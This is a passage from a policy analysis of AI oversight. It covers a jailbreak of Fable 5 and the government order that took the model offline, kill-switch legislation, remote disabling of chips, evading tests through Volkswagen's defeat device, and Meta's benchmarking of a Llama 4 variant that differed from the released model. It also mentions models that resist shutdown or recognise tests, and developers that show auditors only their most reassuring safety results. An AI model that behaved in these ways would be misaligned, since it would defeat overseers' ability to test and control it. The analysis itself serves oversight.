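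The First Amendment argument is weaker against confidential audits. Bernal distinguished making a company address the public, which triggered strict scrutiny, from making it report to the government. An auditor who reads internal records and tests a model doesn't force the developer to tell the public anything. If the auditor then publishes the findings, the opinions are the auditor's own. Legislators worried about the First Amendment could therefore require access for auditors and rely less on reports written by developers. The public would have to trust the auditor, though, as it did when OpenAI redacted the report on the Hugging Face attack.

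Confidentiality also answers most of the trade-secret argument, because information can remain a trade secret when a developer shares it with an auditor who must keep it confidential. If xAI won on this point, a state might have to pay for what it made public, but it could probably still send in auditors. How much protection developers have may depend on how long governments have regulated them. The Ninth Circuit rejected the drug makers' claim partly because companies in a "highly regulated" industry can't reasonably expect to keep such information secret. AI developers could reply that their industry had few rules of this kind when they built their datasets.

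A ruling that AB 2013 is too vague would be the easiest for legislators to address, since they could define the disputed words. But it would push them towards detailed lists of what developers must provide, and a developer can satisfy such a list while leaving out anything legislators failed to foresee.

Lawsuits can also weaken an audit law without defeating it. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for one of the groups supporting California, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could pause and restart laws unpredictably while models become more capable. AB 2013 has stayed in force during xAI's lawsuit, so the company has gained no official delay, but nearly eleven months passed between its complaint and the appeal hearing. If a court suspended an audit law for that long, several generations of models would go unaudited, even if the state eventually won.

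## The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

A company can contest a disclosure law for months while operating much as before, but an order to withdraw a model can leave it only hours to respond. The US government gave Anthropic such an order on 12 June 2026, and by the end of the evening the company was cutting off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide.

### From a phone call to a letter

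Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

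Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, citing a "national security threat" without explaining it. Fortune (2026) reports the same from a source familiar with the company, and adds that Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in several calls that the jailbreak was narrow. Anthropic did not withdraw the model within the 90 minutes. It complied after a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m.

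Anthropic had turned down an earlier request, but it obeyed the order. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report in Dawn. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving a foreign national access to it. The access rule applied to anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, wherever they were, including those who worked for Anthropic.

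The legal basis was export control. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the department had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order on testing AI models that expressly avoided a licensing system.

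Under the order's terms, Americans could keep using both models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the ban also covered foreigners living in the United States. Many people also use a model through another company's software, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out, and Anthropic could hardly know who they all were.

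### Was the order justified?

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the jailbreak had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later reported that all eight models it tested, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could reproduce Fable's one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also warns that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

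The government gave several reasons. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, a condition that fixing the jailbreak would not have met.

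The public evidence on the jailbreak favours Anthropic. The company ran the tests itself, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could easily have contradicted it. The government has not published its assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks. He also said other departments had not formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

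Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved it before release, so Anthropic had some reason to be surprised by the order.

The order's legality is also doubtful. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that under the department's own rules, potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in specified countries, yet it barred foreigners from every country. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote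 access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was insufficient. The government could argue that some of a model's outputs are controlled technology, such as those that help someone build cyberattack tools, or that competitors can train a copy on the answers. Neither argument obviously justifies a ban on all foreign use.

### Nineteen days offline

Most customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. Security teams lost more, because Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations that month. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), more than a hundred executives complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders".

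Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Checking a list of organisations is far easier than checking every user's nationality. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

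By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Besides this fix, it had promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power. Whether the public became safer depends on whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

After the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the company released it to around 20 government-approved organisations while Fable was still offline, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI called the limited release voluntary. OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to DW. The limits ended about two weeks later. A White House official then said that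 "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

Kessler told Congress more frankly that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. But the June order may also have made developers warier of sharing problems with the government. An unnamed lawyer asked in Bloomberg Government why a company would volunteer for tests that might lead to a ban.

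### Why Anthropic could comply within hours

The order would have achieved less if any of several conditions had been different. Anthropic ran Fable and Mythos on servers controlled by itself or by American cloud companies, so it could cut off customers without the customers' cooperation. It was an American company whose managers and money were within the government's reach. It could obey without giving up its objections, because it could say publicly that the order was wrong and negotiate with officials while the models stayed off. The models were also only three days old, and older ones could do much of the same work.

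A government that wants to be able to recall a model has to act before its developer publishes the weights. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the government could still have made the company and American download sites remove the files, and pressed American cloud companies not to run them. That would have kept the model from many casual users, but the government could not have made strangers delete their copies. The later repair would have failed too, because the new classifier is a separate system, and people running their own copies would not have had to use it. Export rules may also not apply to software that is already widely available. The State Department had this problem in 2013, when it told an American group, Defense Distributed, to take down its designs for 3-D-printed guns after people had already copied them. The resulting litigation was still going in 2023,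 although the government had argued that the case was moot because it no longer regulated the files under the same rules (*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023).

If customers held copies of the models on their own machines, an order to the developer would not be enough. The government would have to order each holder to stop using its copy and check that it had. That would be slow but possible within one country, and harder if another state held a copy. Lutnick's letter covered re-exports, so it claimed some authority over the models abroad, but only the other state could have enforced it there.

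Shutting down a model can be technically easy but still harmful if people depend on it. If hospitals or power companies had relied on Fable for a year, switching it off in an evening might have done more damage than the jailbreak. Officials would then hesitate to order a shutdown, and the developer would have a strong bargaining position without refusing anything. A tested fallback reduces this problem. Fable already has one on a small scale, since Opus 4.8 answers when the new classifier blocks a request.

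If the developer had been foreign, the United States could have banned domestic use of the model and pressured cloud companies, but it could not have switched the model off everywhere. American companies might therefore face limits that their Chinese rivals do not. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* cites two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. Even if the gap is four to seven months, as AISI found for open-weight models, removing an American model delays foreign attackers by months at most unless other governments also act.

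Anthropic is a foreign developer to the European Union and Britain. The EU can recall a model from its own market, but it can't order Washington to restore one. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that the June order showed allies they could lose a leading model overnight, which gives them a reason to build their own or rely on open-weight ones. If they do, a future American order will reach fewer of the models in use.

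Finally, a court could have suspended the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate it, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later. The suit had a serious argument, given the doubts about whether access to a model is an export. If a judge had agreed early on, Anthropic could have turned Fable back on while the case continued. Courts should be able to suspend a mistaken order, but they could also suspend a justified one with a weak legal basis. Governments that may need to act within hours would do better to settle their legal authority in advance.

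### California's shutdown clause and the federal bill

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have barred developers from training a model costing more than $100 million until they were able to carry out a "full shutdown." The developer would have held the switch, and the state would have had to ask a court for an order. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* therefore overstates the bill when it describes it as an attempt to create kill switches that governments could use.

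Supporters argued that developers should build a means of shutdown before an emergency, and that a company able to spend $100 million on training can afford one. Opponents worried most that developers could never publish a model's weights if they had to be able to stop every copy. Legislators responded by limiting the duty to copies the developer controls, which made it workable but left out the copies that are hardest to stop. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, still objected that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could switch off.

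Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of their use, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the disclosure duties and whistleblower protections but dropped the shutdown clause and the yearly outside audits. New York's RAISE Act has no shutdown clause either.

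In July 2026 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, revived the idea in a federal bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It goes further than California did because the government could order the shutdown itself:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must be able to shut a model down | Yes, for copies it controls | No | Yes |
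| Government can order a shutdown | Only through a court | No | Yes, after a serious incident |
| Outside audit | Yearly, from 2026 | No | To check that a developer obeyed an order |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 15 days |

The federal bill deals with several of the conditions that made June's order easy. Officials would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when setting the rules, and could require developers to have ways to slow a model down or move its users to a backup or an earlier version. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If officials did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the developer could then go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the average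 daily revenue of a company at the bill's threshold of $500 million a year, and about one day's revenue for a company that takes in $7.3 billion a year.

Yet the bill would not have authorised the June order. It allows a shutdown only after an incident, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through behaviour its developer did not intend. A jailbreak that has harmed nobody doesn't qualify, so a government worried about one would still use export controls. The bill applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it would probably not cover a developer that only publishes weights.

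*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) argues that the switch would create new security risks. That is a fair warning against giving outsiders a direct connection to a developer's servers, but the bill leaves the controls with the company. Moran, quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, argues for the bill on the grounds that people must keep the ability to control the technology they build. The June shutdown showed that they already have this ability for an ordinary hosted chatbot. The bill's requirement would matter more for agents running on many machines at once, where stopping everything quickly may take preparation.

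### Nvidia and the remote disabling of chips

Control over chips might let a government stop a model that its developer can't. The largest models need many advanced chips to run, even when someone has copied the weights or the developer is abroad. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes researchers' proposal to use physical control over hardware for this purpose. In one version, each chip would need a digital licence that expires unless a regulator renews it.

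In August 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, publicly rejected the idea of disabling chips remotely. American legislators had proposed making exported chips report their location, to catch smuggling, and China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspicions that its H20 chip contained a hidden means of control. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. He argued that a permanent control built into the hardware would help hackers and hostile states and would damage trust in American technology. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan to give the government access to encrypted phone calls. Researchers soon found flaws in that chip.

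Nvidia has a commercial interest, because foreign customers are less likely to buy a chip that the US government can turn off, but its security argument is sound. One flaw in the shutdown mechanism could disable data centres around the world, and disabling a chip also stops whatever else it was running, which might be a hospital's records. Supporters answer that the design could require several parties to approve a shutdown and could slow chips down before stopping them, which would make the switch harder to steal or misuse. The mechanism would not affect chips already sold without it, and buyers could turn to a manufacturer that leaves it out.

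Having chips report their location or verify what a data centre has been computing is a more modest measure than disabling them remotely. Neither gives anyone the power to stop a hospital's computers, although Nvidia's worry about added weaknesses applies to both. Remote disabling would also require foreign buyers to trust the government that controls the switch. Since June 2026 they have known that Washington can cut off allies in an afternoon by sending a private letter, without publishing its grounds.

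## When the tested version differs from the released one: Volkswagen and Llama 4

An overseer with all the access it asks for can still reach the wrong conclusion, because a product may behave differently in a test than in use. Volkswagen sold the same diesel cars that were tested, but they met American emissions limits only in the laboratory and released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Meta, Facebook's owner, entered a different model from the one it released. In April 2025 its Llama 4 Maverick came second in a public ranking in a version that the public could not download.

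### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that the model meets emissions limits. In the official laboratory test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Using the same pattern every time makes results comparable, but it also makes the test easy to recognise.

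Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands installed software that turned the emissions controls fully on during tests and made them less effective in normal driving, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* lists clues the software used to recognize a test, such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. Under American law, such software is an illegal "defeat device."

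The discovery began with a study that was not designed to detect cheating. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that diesel cars in Europe exceeded emissions limits on the road by four to seven times on average. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to know how diesel cars performed on American roads, so it hired a team at West Virginia University to measure three of them. The award was about $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

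*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes road tests of three diesel cars. The team checked the cars for faults, connected portable instruments to their exhausts and drove them on five Californian routes that included motorways, city streets and a mountain road. One car also covered nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. The first car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and the second 5 to 20 times. The third mostly met the limit, except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The report did not name the makers, but WVU Today (2015) later confirmed that the first two cars were Volkswagens.

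Both Volkswagens had also passed the official test in a California government laboratory, emitting about half the permitted amount or less. A broken part could not easily explain why the same cars did so well there and so badly on the road. Cold engines could not easily explain it either, because the team began its road measurements with the engines warm. The researchers had also compared their portable instruments with the laboratory's equipment on one of the cars, so measurement error was unlikely to explain the difference.

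But the measurements alone did not prove that Volkswagen was cheating. An engine can do well in a narrow test and badly elsewhere without software that detects the test, and large gaps were common in the earlier European results. Thompson and colleagues suggested a technical cause for part of the first car's excess emissions and limited their conclusions to the three cars. To establish a violation, regulators still had to find out what caused the gap.

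That took another 16 months. According to the EPA's violation notice, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but California's regulator tested them again and found only a limited improvement. Volkswagen admitted using a defeat device in early September 2015, once it was clear that regulators would not certify its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. The EPA issued its notice on 18 September, covering four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

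The threat to withhold certification worked because Volkswagen couldn't sell the next year's cars without it. AISI has no such power over AI developers, so a developer could answer its questions with one technical explanation after another and keep releasing models. The European Commission has more power because it can restrict a model's sale.

In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in an American court after agreeing to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. It had already settled other American claims for up to $14.7 billion, most of it for buying back or repairing cars and compensating owners. These sums may deter other companies, but only if those companies expect someone to measure what their products do outside the official test.

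The United States already had a stricter system than Europe. American regulators re-tested about 15% of vehicles, picked some cars at random and could demand others straight from the assembly line (ICCT, 2015). Yet they missed Volkswagen's software for years, presumably because the repeat tests followed much the same laboratory procedure as the first. A week after the violation notice, the EPA told all carmakers that it was adding tests to detect defeat devices (Vehicle Service Pros, *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*, 2015).

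In Europe, an official working group was preparing road tests before the scandal broke. ICCT (2014) covered 15 diesel cars and 97 trips, and all but one of the outside parties that supplied its European data took part in that group. The EU began to require road tests for new types of car in September 2017, but at first it allowed them a generous 2.1 times the laboratory limit on emissions. Even so, carmakers could no longer satisfy the regulator with laboratory results alone.

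### Llama 4 in a public ranking

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. Its operator, Arena (formerly LMArena), turns the votes into a score similar to a chess rating. When Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for its Maverick model and said the score came from "an experimental chat version".

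The experimental version of Maverick ranked second, or fifth when LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. The Maverick that anyone could download ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, which visitors evidently liked.

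The fall of 30 places makes the released model look worse than it was, because many models in the ranking had almost the same score. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th on an index that combines many tests, out of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time.

Meta partly disclosed this by labelling the entry "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But Meta did not warn readers that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters.

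Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied rumours that the company had trained Llama 4 on "test sets", the questions researchers use to measure a finished model, according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. He blamed the uneven quality users had noticed on services that were still adjusting their software to run the model. Neither statement explains why Meta advertised the score of a version it wasn't releasing.

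Stronger accusations came later. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so it is unclear how much he knew first-hand. Fortune (2026) writes that Meta was "caught manipulating" its published results.

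The public evidence shows that Meta promoted its released model with a score from a different version. This doesn't prove fraud, which requires intent to deceive, and the "Experimental" label is some evidence against such intent. Meta's conduct wasn't obstruction either, because the ranking was voluntary and no authority had demanded anything.

LMArena immediately promised new rules. Under the policy it published in September (LMArena, 2025), it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also covered models that join the ranking up to two weeks before their release. Their developers must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes a model if it finds that they differ. Arena doesn't explain how it would detect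 a difference, so the rule depends heavily on the developer's word.

### Private variants and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Meta had tested many versions besides the one it advertised. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It counted 27 Meta models tested under anonymous names shortly before Llama 4's release, or 43 including a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10 in the main ranking. A developer could see the private scores of all its variants and release the one with the highest score, while the other scores stayed unpublished.

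This practice can raise a score through luck alone. Visitors ask different questions, so even identical models get slightly different scores, and the highest of many scores is probably a lucky one. If the typical error (the standard deviation) is 10 points, the best score among 27 identical models will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale with two identical copies of their own model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

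The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation and give two inconsistent figures for it: a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and one of about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. In LMArena's simulation, which started from real votes, testing 50 variants raised the score by only about 11 points, and the gain shrank as new votes came in. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that helping a developer find its best model is one purpose of a benchmark.

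LMArena is probably right that luck explains little, and fresh votes after release will remove most of it. Its argument about choosing the best model is also reasonable, provided the developer releases that model. But Willison pointed out that LMArena did not address the unpublished scores in an early reply. A reader who sees one good result can't tell whether it came from one attempt or from 27. Singh and colleagues therefore want Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, still allows several private variants and does not commit Arena to publishing their scores.

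Developers also learn from private testing what visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that was 70% examples from the ranking, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about the live ranking. That objection is fair, but training on visitors' questions probably helps at least a little.

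Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete in the ranking, and LMArena had its own reputation to defend. LMArena says that private testing was open to everyone, including Cohere, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories, perhaps because the laboratories didn't know about the option or had fewer models to test.

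Developers may be tempted to make the same kind of selection in safety tests, picking the lowest score instead of the highest. A developer could test ten versions of a model for dangerous abilities and show an auditor only the most reassuring result. Auditors should ask how many versions the developer tested and see all the results.

### How to match the test to the product

Different checks would have worked in the two cases:

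| Check | Volkswagen | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the tested version with the one on sale | Would have found no difference | Would have shown that they differed |
| Repeat the same test after release | Would probably have given the same good result | Gave a much lower rank within about a week |
| Test under conditions the company did not expect | Exposed the excess | Would have added little, because the variant apparently behaved the same way throughout |
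| Examine the software or its logs | Could have revealed the test detection | Would have shown which version was answering |

An auditor who can access both sets of weights can easily prove that two AI models are identical. Software can compute a short fingerprint from a file, and changing even one number in the file gives a different fingerprint. The auditor can record the fingerprint during the test and compare it with the released model's, without keeping a copy of the weights. For a hosted model, the auditor needs white-box access or a supervised check on the developer's servers, and must also confirm that the developer is using the file with the matching fingerprint to serve customers.

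An evaluator with only black-box access can send both versions the same questions many times and compare the answers. That would easily catch a change as visible as Maverick's emoticons, but could miss a behaviour that only a few inputs trigger.

Two models with identical weights can still behave differently, because developers also give a model standing instructions, known as a system prompt, and add filters that block some requests. A useful confirmation that the tested and released versions match would cover these too. When evaluators test a "helpful-only" version, the developer should list every difference between it and the released one and let them check the list.

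Evaluators need to repeat their tests because developers often update a hosted model after release, and a confirmation from launch day can soon be out of date. LMArena could test the released Maverick within days because Meta had published its weights. Evaluators can test a hosted model in much the same way through an ordinary customer account. A developer that expects such tests also has less reason to submit a flattering version beforehand.

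Unannounced tests work best when the developer can't tell the evaluator from a customer. The evaluator could open accounts under another name and use tasks from real work, which also makes it harder for the model to recognise a test. This is the closest equivalent to driving a car on ordinary roads. For a model on restricted release, such as Mythos 5.1, an approved partner would have to agree to run the tests.

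An auditor could use logs to check whether customers get the version it tested, if the developer's servers record which version and settings produced each answer. The auditor would compare the entries from its test with a random sample of entries from customers' use. Because the developer keeps the logs, they need protection against later changes. They should also leave out the evaluators' questions. The European Commission can already have developers switch off logging of its evaluators' work, and a record of only versions and settings would not reveal the test.

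## China's block on American inspections of its audit firms

American regulators could test Volkswagen's cars because the cars were on American roads, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, needed papers and witnesses in mainland China and Hong Kong. For more than a decade, the Chinese government kept the PCAOB from examining them freely. The PCAOB gained full access in 2022, after Congress threatened to end American trading in the shares of about 200 Chinese companies.

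### The duty to inspect, and China's reasons for refusing

A company whose shares trade in the United States must publish accounts that an outside accounting firm has audited. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, to check how well accounting firms do these audits. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the working papers (the auditor's record of what it checked and found) and question the firm's staff.

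The duty extends to foreign auditors. According to the SEC (the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB), the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars firms not registered with the PCAOB from auditing listed companies. The PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, and Fortune (2022) reported that only mainland China and Hong Kong had failed to comply in two decades.

China first objected on grounds of sovereignty. Its securities law, as revised in 2019, bars foreign regulators from investigating or collecting evidence in China on their own, and bars anyone in China from sending securities-related documents abroad without official permission. According to The Accountant, other laws require companies to keep their books in China and restrict foreign access to state secrets. An auditor who gave sensitive papers to the PCAOB without permission could go to prison.

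The worry about secrets was reasonable for some companies, such as a state-owned oil company whose auditor might well hold details of military contracts. But it did not justify withholding the audit papers of every company, including coffee chains and online shops. YJ Fischer, who ran the SEC's international office, called such national-security claims "questionable at best" in a speech excerpted in *China-Based Companies* (2022).

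Chinese law also allowed the authorities to give permission, so they could have admitted the inspectors without changing the law. According to a PCAOB report quoted in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021), other countries had similar legal restrictions, and the PCAOB had signed agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities to deal with them.

Their American registration required the audit firms to obey the PCAOB, but they could not do so without breaking Chinese law.

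### A decade of partial agreements

American officials met their Chinese counterparts in July 2011 to begin what the PCAOB's chairman called "accelerated efforts" to find a cooperative solution, the Journal of Accountancy reported. A memorandum of understanding followed in 2013, and negotiations continued for years, according to Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022). The memorandum covered documents for individual investigations, not routine inspections. By the end of 2021 the PCAOB had never carried out a full inspection of a mainland firm and had often met interference from the authorities, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Designates China and Hong Kong Unavailable for Audit Investigations*.

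The Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing audit working papers before the Americans saw them, and on having a cooperative agreement before allowing any access. According to the report that Flook quotes, they then took positions that prevented such agreements from taking effect. China could therefore both limit what inspectors saw and delay the inspections. It could always point to the next round of talks while its companies kept raising money in New York.

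The PCAOB could have revoked the Chinese audit firms' registration. But that would have punished them for obeying their own government, which had shown little sign of caring whether they stayed registered in the United States.

### How the 2020 law counts the years

Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, the PCAOB must determine each year whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from inspecting and investigating audit firms "completely". If so, the SEC lists the companies whose annual accounts an affected firm audited (Conventus Law, 2022). After three consecutive years on the list, a company's shares can no longer trade on American exchanges or over the counter. Because the Act treated incomplete access the same as none, a partial agreement could not delay the trading ban.

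The PCAOB (2021) made its first findings against mainland China and Hong Kong on 16 December 2021. Fifteen firms there audited 191 companies with a combined market value of about $1.9 trillion. Congress was already considering a trading ban after two years of such findings, a limit it adopted in December 2022. On that timetable, inspections would have to finish by early November 2022 for the companies to avoid a ban, according to Freshfields' *Pressure builds to resolve lack of access to audit papers*.

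The law shifted the consequences of refusal from the audit firms to their clients. Those clients included some of China's largest companies, a few of them state-owned, which could put more pressure on their government than an accounting firm could. The clients couldn't hand over the audit papers themselves, so lobbying was one of their few options. Some looked for ways around the law instead, according to Compliance Week's *All Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act articles*, and the SEC warned American auditors against taking on Chinese clients without full access to earlier audits.

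The method was blunt because an honest company could lose its listing over a policy it had no part in, which would also hurt its American shareholders. The defence is that investors can't easily tell honest companies from dishonest ones when nobody is allowed to inspect their auditors. Several years' notice also gave shareholders time to sell and companies time to move their listings elsewhere.

China started to give way before any company lost its listing. In April 2022 it moved to relax its rule on foreign audit inspections, according to GlobalCapital's *The week in review*, and its securities regulator began passing documents to the PCAOB for three investigations. A formal agreement followed on 26 August, 20 months after the law passed. Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB, said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (Williams (2022), in *PCAOB Secures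 Complete Access to Inspect, Investigate Chinese Firms*). She had an incentive to praise Congress, but the timing supports her claim, since a decade of talks without a deadline had achieved little. China's slowing economy may also have made foreign capital harder to give up.

Beijing could also protect its secrets by taking sensitive companies off American exchanges. In May, Fischer had suggested delisting a "subset" of such companies, according to Johnson and Xie (2022), in *US SEC official says issues with US-listed Chinese firms remain significant*. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. China could then open the remaining companies' audit papers at less risk.

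### The August 2022 agreement and the first inspections

The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* of August 2022 lists three main terms:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors see complete working papers and can keep what they need.
- It can interview, and take testimony from, everyone who worked on the audits.

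China got some concessions on procedure. Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* (2022) reports that inspectors could at first view certain "restricted data" only on site, though the PCAOB could still keep what it needed and pass it to the SEC. The Chinese securities regulator arranged for witnesses to appear, and the first inspections took place in Hong Kong, not on the mainland. China could therefore say that its authorities had cooperated with a foreign regulator, which is easier to reconcile with sovereignty than unannounced American inspections in Beijing.

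The PCAOB treated the first inspections as a test of the agreement. According to its December 2022 *FACT SHEET*, more than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They chose eight audits of types that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies. They added one of the eight after a firm disclosed new information on the first day, to test whether they could change their selection without asking anyone. They also demanded two large document transfers by fixed dates, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines.

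The PCAOB reported no redactions or withheld papers, and withdrew its findings against China in December. The inspectors tested China's promise well by asking for exactly what it had refused before. They would have learned much less about whether the access was complete by starting with easy cases.

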